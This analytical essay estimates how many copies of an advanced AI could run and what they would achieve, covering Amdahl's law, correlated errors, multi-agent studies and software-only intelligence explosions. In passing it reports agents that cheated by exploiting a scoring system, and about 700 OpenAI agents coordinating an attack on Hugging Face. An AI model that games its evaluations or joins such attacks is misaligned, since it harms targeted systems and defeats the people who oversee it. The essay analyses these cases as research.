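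A digital worker in this sense differs from a copy. Nineteen trillion tokens a day is about 220 million a second. If each copy produced 50 to 100 tokens a second, two to four million copies were running at any moment. So millions of copies of one model already exist, although most are answering unrelated questions from different users. Groups that work together on one project can be much smaller, like the thousand or so agents involved in the attack on Hugging Face.

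Other forecasters have divided the available computing power by what a brain is thought to use. If a brain does 10^15 operations a second, OpenAI's 10^25 operations a day could run only about 100,000 workers. Epoch AI calls this 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but that estimate, 7 million, is only about 70 times larger. The result also depends heavily on the figure assumed for the brain, ranging from more than a million workers at 10^14 operations a second, the lowest estimate mentioned earlier, to about a hundred at 10^18.

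The two methods disagree because GPT-5 seems to use far less computing per token than a brain. At 10^15 operations a second and 8 tokens a second, a brain would use more than 10^14 operations per token, hundreds of times as many as GPT-5. Counting tokens makes more sense for tasks that language models can already do, since we can observe how many tokens the models need. The brain method would be a better guide if ASI turned out to need about as much computing as a brain, or more.

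Epoch AI has since published better figures for chips. According to its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), about half of OpenAI's computing in 2025 went to running models. OpenAI had 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of that year, and half of that is about 870,000, or 1.8 times the number in the earlier calculation. With the other assumptions unchanged, OpenAI could have run about 13 million digital workers. Anthropic, with 1.19 million H100-equivalents, could have run about 9 million if it divided its computing the same way. On the same basis, the five largest developers, with 6.1 million between them, could have run about 45 million, or a little over 1 percent of the world's workforce.

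But newer models may need more computing per token. Epoch AI used GPT-5's price of $10 per million output tokens, whereas OpenAI charges $50 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*. If the whole difference reflected extra computing, OpenAI's 13 million workers would fall to about 2.5 million. Prices also include profit, so the reduction could be smaller. More chips don't guarantee more copies, because developers may prefer to use the extra chips for a more capable model.

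### Fewer copies that think for longer

Developers can also make a model more capable by letting it reason for longer before it answers. This takes more tokens, so the same chips complete fewer tasks. GPT-6 Astra has five effort settings, and Artificial Analysis ran the same set of tests on each. The last column shows how many tasks the model could complete at each setting with the tokens it would use for 100 tasks at low effort.

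| Effort | Intelligence score | Tokens used on all tests | Minutes per task | Tasks for the same tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 10.3 million | 3.1 | 100 |
| Medium | 52 | 18.2 million | 6.6 | 57 |
| High | 55 | 25.6 million | 8.0 | 40 |
| Extra high | 55 | 32.3 million | 9.4 | 32 |
| Max | 57 | 54.3 million | 19.2 | 19 |

Moving from low to medium effort added nine points and used less than twice as many tokens. Moving from extra high to max added only two points, while using 68 percent more tokens and taking twice as long. The best models can be even slower. Claude Fable 5.2, which by late November led the Artificial Analysis index with a score of 65, took 41.5 minutes per task at maximum effort.

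If the first ASI relied heavily on long reasoning, there might not be many copies of it. The online essay *Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs* makes this argument about the first AIs to outperform top human experts. Earlier forecasts assumed that the chips used to train such an AI could then run tens or hundreds of millions of human equivalents. The number could be far smaller if each copy needs long reasoning to outperform experts.

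The essay's rough calculation assumes that in about three years, a leading company will have $15 million worth of computing per hour, a top expert will cost $300 an hour, and the AI will at first cost ten times as much. The company could then afford to run 5,000 AIs at a time. Each would work about four times as many hours as a person, so together they would do the work of 20,000 experts.

The $15 million comes from assuming that OpenAI's spending on computing would triple each year from about $5 billion. It would then reach $45 billion in the second year, close to the $50 billion OpenAI planned for 2026. The other important number, ten times the cost of an expert, is just an illustration. If the AI cost the same as an expert, the answer would be 200,000, and if it cost a hundred times as much, it would be 2,000.

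Any shortage of copies might not last. The essay points out that GPT-4o mini came out roughly a year and a half after GPT-4, was about 100 times cheaper and was perhaps about as capable. That is a 20-fold improvement per year, though the author admits to choosing a striking example. If AI researchers made progress faster, and the number of human equivalents grew 50-fold a year, it would go from 20,000 to a million in one year. In the comments, the author suggests that the shortage might last three months or less. This would require much faster progress, since 50-fold annual growth would bring the number to only about 53,000 after three months.

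By the time the company could run many copies of an AI as capable as a top expert, it could also use its chips to run fewer copies of a much smarter one. It might therefore never run as many copies as it could. The owners of an ASI would face the same kind of choice, such as whether to use it for a million quick answers or a thousand carefully considered ones.

### Copying the file and finding the chips

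Copying a model takes much less time than finding the hardware to run it. The weights in Dean's example take up 5 terabytes, or 40 trillion bits. A link of 100 gigabits a second, common in large data centres, could transfer them in under seven minutes, and the weights of Kimi K3 in about two. On a home connection of 100 megabits a second, Dean's model would take more than four and a half days.

The file could spread faster still if every data centre that received it passed it on. If the number of data centres with the file doubled every seven minutes, it would pass 1,000 in 70 minutes, provided they all had fast enough links. Rapid copying is the part of the popular picture that follows from ASI being software, and it would still be rapid if the model were very large.

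But each of those data centres would need unused chips. The weights alone would fill the memory of about 17 Nvidia Rubin chips, which hold 288 gigabytes each, and the copies would need more memory for the text they were working on. Chips are expensive, so owners try to keep them busy, and a new model can usually start running only if someone stops using the chips for something else.

Running many copies is easiest for a company that already serves models to millions of customers. It could replace the old model on its chips with a new one and have a very large number of copies within hours. Once the weights are in memory, starting another copy takes only as long as reading its instructions. Dean's 1,000 chips have the memory bandwidth of 200,000 H100s, so OpenAI's entire stock at the end of 2025 could have run about 3.8 million copies of his model, though that would have left no chips for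 training, research or paying customers.

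## What extra speed and extra copies would be worth

A company that can run either a few fast copies of an AI or many slow ones has to work out what each would achieve. A programmer who thinks a thousand times faster still has to wait for tests to run, and a thousand programmers working on the same program will often duplicate each other's work.

### When only part of a project speeds up

Amdahl's law, which Sotala cited as a limit on parallel processors, applies to whole projects too. Suppose an AI can do a fraction *p* of a project *s* times faster, and the rest takes as long as before. The project as a whole then runs faster by a factor of:

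1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose a laboratory project would take people 100 weeks, with 90 spent reading, planning and analysing results and 10 spent waiting for cells to grow. An AI that thinks 100 times faster would do its part in 0.9 weeks, but the cells would still need 10. The project would take 10.9 weeks, so it would be about 9 times faster, not 100.

| Share of the project that speeds up | AI 10 times faster | AI 100 times faster | AI 10,000 times faster |
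|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90 percent | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10.0 |
| 99 percent | 9.2 | 50 | 99 |

In the middle row, going from 100 to 10,000 times human speed saves less than a week. Such speeds are worth having only for work that is almost entirely thinking, such as proving theorems.

The formula treats the slow part as fixed, which is too pessimistic. A team with almost unlimited time to think could choose its experiments better, replace some with simulations and run others side by side. If that cut the waiting from ten weeks to four, the same project would be about 20 times faster.

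Anthropic has run into Amdahl's law, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026). In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, most of it written by Claude. Review then became the bottleneck because people couldn't keep up. In an internal poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that AI had raised output about fourfold. These are the company's own figures, and staff may be poor judges of their own productivity, but they fit the pattern of a large speed-up in one step producing a smaller one overall. Anthropic has since started to automate review as well. Claude now checks every proposed change, and the company found that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

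### Amodei on the returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, considered the same problem for science and society as a whole in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He borrows the economists' idea of marginal returns. An air force needs both planes and pilots, so hiring more pilots doesn't help much once it has run out of planes. Amodei suggests asking how much a given task would benefit from more intelligence, and what else the task needs.

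He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times faster than a person. He lists five things that would hold it back:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells and animals grow at a fixed rate, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
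- Some systems are too chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead.
- People and their laws slow things down, for example through the rules for clinical trials.
- Physical laws set limits, such as the speed of light.

Amodei expects these limits to matter most at first. Over time, an AI could find ways around many of them, perhaps by developing a laboratory test that replaces a slow animal experiment.

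He still thinks the returns in biology would be high. By his estimate, about one major discovery a year, such as a new way to edit genes, drives more than half of the field's progress. He thinks having many more talented researchers could raise that rate tenfold or more. His evidence is that the same people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck, and that many of the discoveries could have come earlier. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes.

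This evidence comes from successes. We don't know how many equally clever ideas failed because the biology turned out differently, and a faster thinker would have had those failures too. Even Amodei's optimistic estimate implies steeply diminishing returns, since adding millions of very fast geniuses yields roughly ten times as many discoveries.

His list may also understate what an ASI could do. The AI he describes is only somewhat better than the best humans, and an ASI might need fewer experiments to reach the same conclusion. Legal limits would constrain only an AI that respected them. He acknowledges this by setting aside AIs with harmful goals. Amodei's later essay about risks, *The Adolescence of Technology*, starts from the same description of powerful AI.

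In the June 2026 paper that The Next Web covered, Anthropic took a similar view of the limits on AI that designs its own successors. Such an AI still could not quickly find out what a drug does over decades of use, or hold an election earlier than the constitution allows.

### Diminishing returns to extra workers

Extra workers also get in each other's way. Economists who study research often assume that the rate of progress is proportional to *N*^λ, where *N* is the number of researchers and λ (lambda) is usually between 0 and 1. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If λ is 0.5, progress grows with the square root of their number, so 100 times as many researchers make only 10 times as much progress.

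| λ | 100 times the workforce | 10,000 times | 1,000,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4 | 16 | 63 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.7 | 25 | 630 | 16,000 |
| 1 | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

There are several reasons to expect λ to be below 1. Two teams may work on the same idea without knowing it. Researchers pursue the best ideas first, so extra researchers work on less promising ones. People in large groups also spend more of their time keeping each other informed.

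Nobody knows what λ would be for copies of an ASI. A million copies would be worth 250 times as much if λ were 0.7 as they would if it were 0.3.

Extra speed doesn't cause duplication, so a low λ favours fewer, faster copies. Dean's 1,000 imagined chips could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second or 10,000 copies at 960. If progress is proportional to speed times *N*^λ and λ is 0.5, the smaller, faster group makes about three times as much progress, even though it produces about half as many tokens. The larger group does better only if λ is above about 0.8. But if communication between chips limited the fast copies to 200 tokens a second, as Erdil's formula implies, the larger group would make more progress at λ = 0.5.

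### Copies that make the same mistakes

In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton reported on a competition at a fair to guess the weight of an ox. The guesses varied widely, but their median was within 0.8 percent of the true weight because people made different mistakes, which largely cancelled out.

Copies of one model don't have this advantage. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, gave rough estimation problems to teams of up to 30 copies of the same small open-weight model. If *b* is the error that all copies share and σ² is the variance of their individual errors, the average of *N* estimates has an expected squared error of:

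*b*² + σ²/*N*

Adding copies reduces only the error that the copies don't share. In the experiment, shared error made up about 87 percent of the total, so averaging made the estimates only about 6 percent more accurate.

Voting has the same weakness. As the number of copies grows, the vote settles on whatever answer the model gives most often, right or wrong. On a set of school maths problems, a single copy was right 34 percent of the time. With 30 copies, at least one was right 54 percent of the time, but voting captured almost none of that potential. (These scores are low partly because the models were small and most had to give an answer before explaining it.)

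A standard formula converts correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones. If ρ (rho) is the average correlation between the errors of any two voters, *N* votes are worth:

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1) × ρ)

*Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a paper on competition mathematics, gives the example of eight attempts by one model with a correlation of 0.3, which are worth 2.6 independent votes. However many copies vote, the total can't exceed 1 divided by the correlation, so a million copies would be worth only 3.3 votes here. The paper also reports that telling each copy to use a different strategy, such as working backwards from the answer, did not solve this.

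Different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. If that trend continues, buying ASIs from several companies might give little protection against shared errors.

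Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were related, and used the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The nine models' votes were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94 percent accuracy by voting, but the panel reached 72 percent, no better than its best member. On this and two similar tasks, human judges' votes were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, so people also share mistakes, though less than the models do.

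The loss from voting was larger in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4 percent of the questions, but voting could not identify which model was right.

Discussion can make the problem worse. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), three agents debated for twelve rounds. By the end they were worth between 1.02 and 1.07 independent voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 when each agent revised its answer alone. So if a thousand copies of an ASI discussed a plan and all said it was safe, their agreement would be little better evidence than one copy's opinion.

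### When copies are worth more

Shared mistakes matter less when someone can check the answers. If each copy has an independent chance *p* of solving a problem, the chance that at least one of *N* copies succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With a 1 percent chance each, at least one of 300 copies would succeed about 95 percent of the time. In practice, some problems are beyond every copy. Many copies would still be useful for mathematical proofs and computer programs, because a machine can often pick out a correct answer, but business strategies and safety judgements are harder to check.

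For work that can't be checked, an owner may do better to let one copy think for longer than to have many copies vote. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) compares the two options in a simplified mathematical model. In its example, an agent with a basic amount of thinking time fails about 16 percent of the time, and unlimited thinking would lower this to 8 percent. If all copies succeed or fail together in a share ρ of cases, and fail independently in the rest, a vote among very many copies still fails in ρ × 16 percent of cases. Voting therefore does better than unlimited thinking only if ρ is below about one half. The failure rates are only illustrative, but the better option in the model depends on how often copies fail together, which is why measuring correlations between copies matters so much.

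Copies can benefit from sharing their progress even when a machine can check the answers. *WybeCoder* (2026) describes a system that writes programs together with proofs that they are correct. One team of agents that shared partial results did better than two separate teams splitting the same computing budget, until that budget reached about 1,200 calls to the model. For agents that worked step by step, separate attempts became the better choice after only about 22 calls.

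### Testing teams against single agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether small teams of agents do better than one agent with the same total computing budget. The study compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using nine models from three companies. Some teams had a coordinator, some talked among themselves, and others worked separately and combined their answers.

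| Task | Change in success rate with a team instead of one agent |
|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57 to +81 percent |
| Business software tasks | −11 to +6 percent |
| Fixing software bugs | −15 to −2 percent |
| Planning in a Minecraft-like game | −70 to −39 percent |

Across all tasks and team designs, the average change was −0.3 percent. Teams did well at financial analysis because one agent could read official filings while another read the news and a third looked at a company's operations. In the planning game, each step depended on the one before. A single agent completed a task in three steps by looking up a recipe, moving the materials into place and crafting the object. A team assigned different agents to research the recipe, check the materials and craft the object, so it spent much of its budget on messages.

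Teams also tended to help less when a single agent already did well. The researchers estimated that adding agents stopped helping once one agent alone succeeded on about 45 percent of tasks. They offered this as a practical rule, and later work suggests it doesn't apply everywhere.

In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, Yang and Shi (2026) tested the rule on customer service for airlines, shops and phone companies, with another model playing the customer. Each team had one agent to talk to the customer, one to use the database and one to advise on company policy. The team did worse than a single agent in 12 of 13 valid comparisons and tied in the other. In the main analysis, its success rate averaged 28 percentage points lower. Without a budget limit, the team at best matched the single agent, while using 5.5 times as many tokens.

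The team's design may explain part of this. The agent that gave the orders never saw the technical descriptions of the database tools, and the database agent carried out only about a quarter of the requested changes exactly as ordered. Human organisations make similar mistakes, but a better-designed team would probably have lost by less.

*MiroFlow* (2026) also supports the idea that the type of task matters. It describes a system for online research in which several agents generally did better than one, except on a set of strongly sequential tasks. The paper suggests that agents lose information when they hand over work, and that a single agent can more easily notice its own mistakes because it remembers its earlier steps.

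None of these experiments measures λ for an ASI. Kim, Gu and colleagues used at most four agents and kept the budget fixed, so each extra agent left less for the others. An owner with spare chips could add copies without reducing the others' share. But the experiments show that a task that is easy for one agent can become harder when several share it. An estimate of "human equivalents" based on tokens would not account for this.

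### Anthropic's nine researchers

The most impressive result for parallel copies comes from *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, which Anthropic published in April 2026. Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. This is a small-scale version of people trying to supervise an AI smarter than themselves.

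The score measures how much of the gap between the two models the training closes. A score of 0 means the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it did as well as if it had learned from the correct answers. Two human researchers spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and reached 0.23. The nine agents reached 0.97 in five days. They worked a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000.

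Each agent had its own workspace, could post findings on a shared forum, and could download the others' code. Each also started with a different, deliberately vague suggestion about what to try. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that without these suggestions, the copies soon concentrated on a few similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still scored almost three times as high as the humans. A low λ describes this kind of duplication, which a few sentences of instruction reduced.

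The comparison with humans is less clear than the figures of 97 percent and 23 percent suggest. If the two researchers worked eight hours a day, they spent about 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' total. They were also tuning earlier methods, while the agents could invent new ones and submit as many answers for scoring as they liked. Some agents tried to cheat, for example by using the scoring system to work out the correct answers. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified these entries.

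The best method also worked on new types of problem, scoring 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding. The second-best scored 0.75 on maths but made coding results worse. When the researchers tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's real training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues say it was one that had scored 0.78, so the best method may not have had a full-scale test.

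Anthropic chose a problem that suited automation unusually well, because the agents could get an objective score for each idea within hours. The experiment shows that a group of copies can make fast progress on such a problem, but the researchers report no comparison with a single agent working for 800 hours, so it's unclear how much of that progress came from using nine copies.

### Pooled learning

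Copies might do better than a human team of the same size if each could learn whatever the others learned. They could do this by averaging their weight changes, as Hinton describes. If training on one copy's data would raise a certain weight by 0.02, and training on another's would raise it by 0.04, both copies raise it by 0.03, so each learns something from both sets of data. This works because the copies start with the same weights, so each weight has the same function in every copy, which is not true of the connections in two people's brains.

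Bostrom imagined something similar for AIs already at work. In a passage that AI Impacts reprints, he describes a billion copies that regularly synchronise their databases, so that each knows everything any of them learned in the previous hour. If one copy discovered how to repair a particular engine, the others would know how after the next synchronisation.

In 2026, deployed models did little of this, because their weights were normally frozen by the time customers used them. A company may train the next version on users' conversations, which spreads the lessons to every copy weeks or months later. Some companies update more often, such as the coding company Cursor, which said in 2025 that it was retraining its autocomplete model on users' reactions and releasing new versions several times a day. But this was a specialised model that learned from a simple signal, whether the user accepted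 its suggestion.

Running copies mostly share what they learn as text, as Anthropic's nine agents did on their forum. Wen and colleagues found that the agents did worse when they had to search a remote database for each other's findings than when all the findings were in their own workspace, where they could come across things by browsing that they hadn't known to look for. Text is easy to check and works between different models, but each copy has to spend time reading it, and the text takes up working memory. A copy also forgets the text at the end of the task unless it has saved notes.

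Faster sharing would raise λ by preventing copies from repeating each other's work. But it would also make the copies more alike, so they would be less likely to notice each other's mistakes. Human scientists have a similar problem when everyone in a field reads the same papers. The owner of a million copies might therefore keep some of them from learning what the others had concluded.

### Common goals

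Bostrom's other reason to expect copies to work well together is that they could share a goal. Human organisations waste effort because their members have different aims. An employee may hide a mistake to protect a promotion, and a manager may hire more people than necessary to look important. Bostrom thought a "copy clan", a group of nearly identical programs with a common goal, would avoid such problems.

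Having the same weights doesn't guarantee that copies of today's models share goals, because much of what a copy tries to do depends on its instructions. A buyer and a seller can each use a copy of the same model to negotiate against the other. The copies would form a clan in Bostrom's sense only if they shared a further goal that took priority over their instructions.

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately pooled their efforts, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*. Some risked their own chance of success to help the group, as members of a copy clan would. So copies can start cooperating without anyone telling them to, and can put the group's interests first.

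But the agents all had the same assignment, which may explain their common goal without loyalty between copies. Students who face the same impossible exam might also share answers. The agents also didn't act as one mind. Only about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, and some objected to what others proposed. The outside investigators examined only a small part of the episode, and they relied on AI tools that sometimes missed evidence or made mistakes.

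A better test would give copies of one model conflicting assignments and let them communicate. If they helped each other even when this interfered with their own assignments, that would be much stronger evidence of a common goal.

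## Whether better software could make up for a fixed supply of chips

The owner of many copies of an AI could set them to work on AI research. If they found a way to run the same model with half the computing power, the owner could run twice as many copies on the same chips and use the extra copies to look for the next improvement. An improved program can reach every data centre within hours, whereas an improved chip has to be manufactured first. If AI progress kept accelerating this way on a fixed stock of chips, the result would be a software-only intelligence explosion.

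The research organisation Forethought has published some of the main arguments that better software could make up for a fixed supply of chips. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson count almost everything except the chips as software, including the model's design, the training method, the training data, and the tools and instructions that developers build around a model.

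### When progress would speed up

Feedback doesn't guarantee acceleration, because researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first. Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months, after which the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. If each doubling takes three times as much research as the last, the second will take 18 months and the third 27. If each takes only one and a half times as much, the second will take 9 months and the third less than 7. Mathematically, infinitely many doublings would then fit into four years, although real software would reach some limit first.

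Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe the rate at which software improves with a formula:

θ × *A*^φ × *F*^λ

Here *A* is software quality, *F* is research effort, and θ is a constant. If φ (phi) is below 1, each further percentage improvement is harder to find than the last. λ is the penalty for having many researchers work at once, as in the earlier discussion of extra copies.

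If AI does all the research, and its effort grows in proportion to *A*, then the software improves at a rate proportional to *A*^(φ + λ). Dividing by *A* gives the percentage growth rate, which rises as the software gets better only if:

φ + λ > 1

In the example, λ is 1, and φ is about −0.6 in the slow case and 0.4 in the fast one. Whitfill and Wu think AI research might meet this condition, but describe the evidence as mixed.

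### Ideas need chips to test them

AI research needs chips as well as researchers, because researchers have to train models to find out which of their ideas work. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that AI companies are short of computing power for experiments, not of researchers. It quotes a Google DeepMind researcher's guess that the company's Gemini programme would go about five times faster with ten times as much computing power.

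AIs that do research would make the shortage worse, because they run on chips that could otherwise run experiments. The article concludes that if an AI's ideas are no better than those of the best human researcher, a company should run no copies of it. This goes too far, because such an AI could still save chip time by catching a bug before an experiment starts. But a company with a fixed number of chips would have to divide them between running these AIs and running experiments.

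How much this matters depends on how easily extra thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure that ease with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). It is near 0 for Amodei's planes and pilots and very high for two brands of petrol.

Whitfill and Wu use a standard formula for combining two inputs:

*F* = (γ*K*^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)*L*^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

*K* is the computing power available for experiments, *L* is research labour, and γ (gamma) is the weight on computing. Suppose the weights are equal, and *K* and *L* both start at 1, so *F* is also 1. The company then increases its research labour a thousandfold but gets no more chips. If σ is 0.5, the exponents inside the brackets are −1, and research effort becomes:

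1 / (0.5 + 0.5/1,000) ≈ 2

If σ is 2, the same calculation gives (0.5 + 0.5 × √1,000)², or about 266. The formula has special forms at σ = 1, where effort is the square root of *K* × *L*, and at σ = 0, where it equals the smaller input.

| σ | Effort with 1,000 times the labour | With 1,000,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.833 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
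| 1 | 32 | 1,000 | none |
| 2 | 266 | 250,000 | none |

When σ is below 1, no amount of extra labour can push research effort above a ceiling. Progress could then keep accelerating only if φ were above 1. Whitfill and Wu find a φ above 1 fairly implausible, because a fixed team of human researchers could then set off an explosion without help from AI. Even with the ceiling, there could be a large burst of progress. At σ = 0.833, research could at first go up to 32 times faster, then slow down as ideas got harder to find.

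### What four companies' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from how AI companies reacted as chips became cheaper relative to staff. If chips can easily replace researchers, a company should respond by buying much more computing per employee. For a company that minimises its costs, the formula implies:

ln(*K*/*H*) = constant + σ × ln(*w*/*r*)

Here *H* is the number of employees, *w* is the average wage and *r* is the price of computing. So if wages rise 1 percent relative to the price of computing, computing per employee should rise about σ percent.

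They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, but figures weren't available for every year, so they had only 27 data points, one per company per year. The wage data came from financial statements and from sources such as job adverts and salary websites. They estimated spending on research computing from a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year.

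With these data, the estimate of σ was 2.58, which would make researchers and chips strong substitutes. A second model replaced computing with the number of experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs. Such experiments need more computing as models grow. In this model, the estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, the value at which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

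The two models lead to different explanations of why the companies spent a growing share of their money on computing over this period. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, which under the first model suggests that companies readily replaced labour with chips. But the price of a single frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages, which under the second model suggests that companies had to keep paying for experiments they couldn't do without.

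Neither estimate is reliable. Research computing is always a third of training computing in these data, so the number of frontier-sized experiments never changes. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. They also point out that if the first model were right, adding training computing to the calculation should not have changed the answer. When they calculated chip prices differently, the first model gave a σ of 0.89. They describe this as similar to their first estimate, but that estimate was above 1, and a σ below 1 means there is a ceiling.

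### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, avoid having to estimate σ by measuring the strength of the whole loop. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration multiplies three elasticities, each of which is the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1 percent:

(efficiency gained from research) × (research gained from capability) × (capability gained from efficiency) > 1

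They estimate that software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, which makes the first elasticity about 1. They use Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities for the third. Tripling the computing used to train a model adds about seven points to its score, and they assume that tripling software efficiency does the same. The loop sustains itself only if those seven points triple research effort in turn, which is about 15 percent more research per point.

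They then estimate how much research each point has added. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have since estimated that AI made them four times as productive, a gain of about 9 percent per point. To reach the threshold, those 16 points would have had to raise research output roughly tenfold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough", and they think even the fourfold estimate is probably too high.

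But 9 percent is an average over more than a year, and the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones did. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Anthropic tested how well its models choose the next step in a research project. Its 2025 models beat human researchers half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time in April 2026.

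Even if the loop passed the threshold, the acceleration might be brief. Amdahl's law applies here too, so if AI could improve only half of a training run, it could at most halve the cost. METR found signs of such limits when it paid for AI agents to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Returns on money spent on human researchers diminished much more slowly.

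The acceleration might also be narrow. AI improves most easily at tasks that a computer can check, such as making code run faster, and those skills could be enough to keep the acceleration going. The resulting system might be extraordinarily good at optimising software but mediocre at running a business or treating patients, and so fall short of ASI.

### Automating more tasks and doing them more cheaply

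Simple models of the loop treat research effort as one quantity, so enough weak researchers can match any strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that some number of first-year computing students could then do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of that work a chip can do.

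An explosion requires AI to quickly learn more tasks and need less computing power for each one. If AI became more efficient but never learned to do certain tasks, people would still have to do them, which would limit the pace of progress. If it learned more tasks without becoming more efficient, its owner would have to spread the same computing power over more work. The number of AI researchers would stay the same while ideas got harder to find.

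Tadepalli expresses these requirements as two returns, both of which must be above 1:

- Efficiency return = *g*ν / *g*R
- Capability return = *g*α / ((1 − σ) × *g*R)

Here *g*ν is the growth rate of efficiency, *g*R is the growth rate of research effort, and *g*α is the rate at which the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks. σ measures how easily one research task can replace another, and Tadepalli sets it at 0.61.

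He estimates that efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold. Dividing the logarithm of the first figure by that of the second gives an efficiency return of 1.07, which is barely enough.

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli starts from METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. This horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He combines it with data on how long research tasks take, and estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work that still needs people. He attributes a little under half of the horizon's growth to software and the rest to more computing power for training. This gives a capability return of 3.45, well above 1, but his calculation of how work divides between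 short and long tasks relies on 15 tasks that took people more than four hours.

Tadepalli then ran the calculation 200,000 times with different plausible inputs. Both returns were above 1 in 49 percent of the runs, though he warns that this isn't the probability of an explosion. Efficiency had the lower return in 80 percent of the runs. An explosion never happened when efficiency grew at the slowest rates he considered, but happened 85 percent of the time when it grew at the fastest.

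The model leaves out the chips needed for experiments, which Tadepalli calls one of the biggest potential obstacles. Including them as a research input could raise the growth rate of research effort from 0.86 to about 1.15. The efficiency return would then be 0.8, too low for an explosion.

### How fast software is improving

Tadepalli and Cunningham et al. both collect estimates of how quickly AI software becomes more efficient. The estimates differ greatly, partly because they measure different things.

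| What researchers measured | Improvement per year |
|---|---|
| Training, counting only gains that don't depend on the model's size | 1.1-fold |
| Training small models | 1.5-fold |
| Training the largest models | 2.5-fold |
| Training language models, 2012 to 2023 | about 3-fold |
| Running open-weight models, excluding cheaper hardware | 3.2-fold |
| Training and later refinements together | 3.5- to 10-fold |
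| Price of running a model with a given level of ability | 9- to 900-fold |

The figure of about 3 comes from an Epoch AI analysis of 231 language models. It compares how much computing different models needed in initial training to reach the same performance. The analysis leaves out later improvements, such as training a model to reason before it answers, and estimates that include them are higher.

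Prices fall much faster because they also reflect cheaper chips and changes in companies' profit margins. Companies can also do extra training to make a model cheaper to run, for example through distillation. This lowers the price for customers without an equal gain in the overall efficiency of training and running the model.

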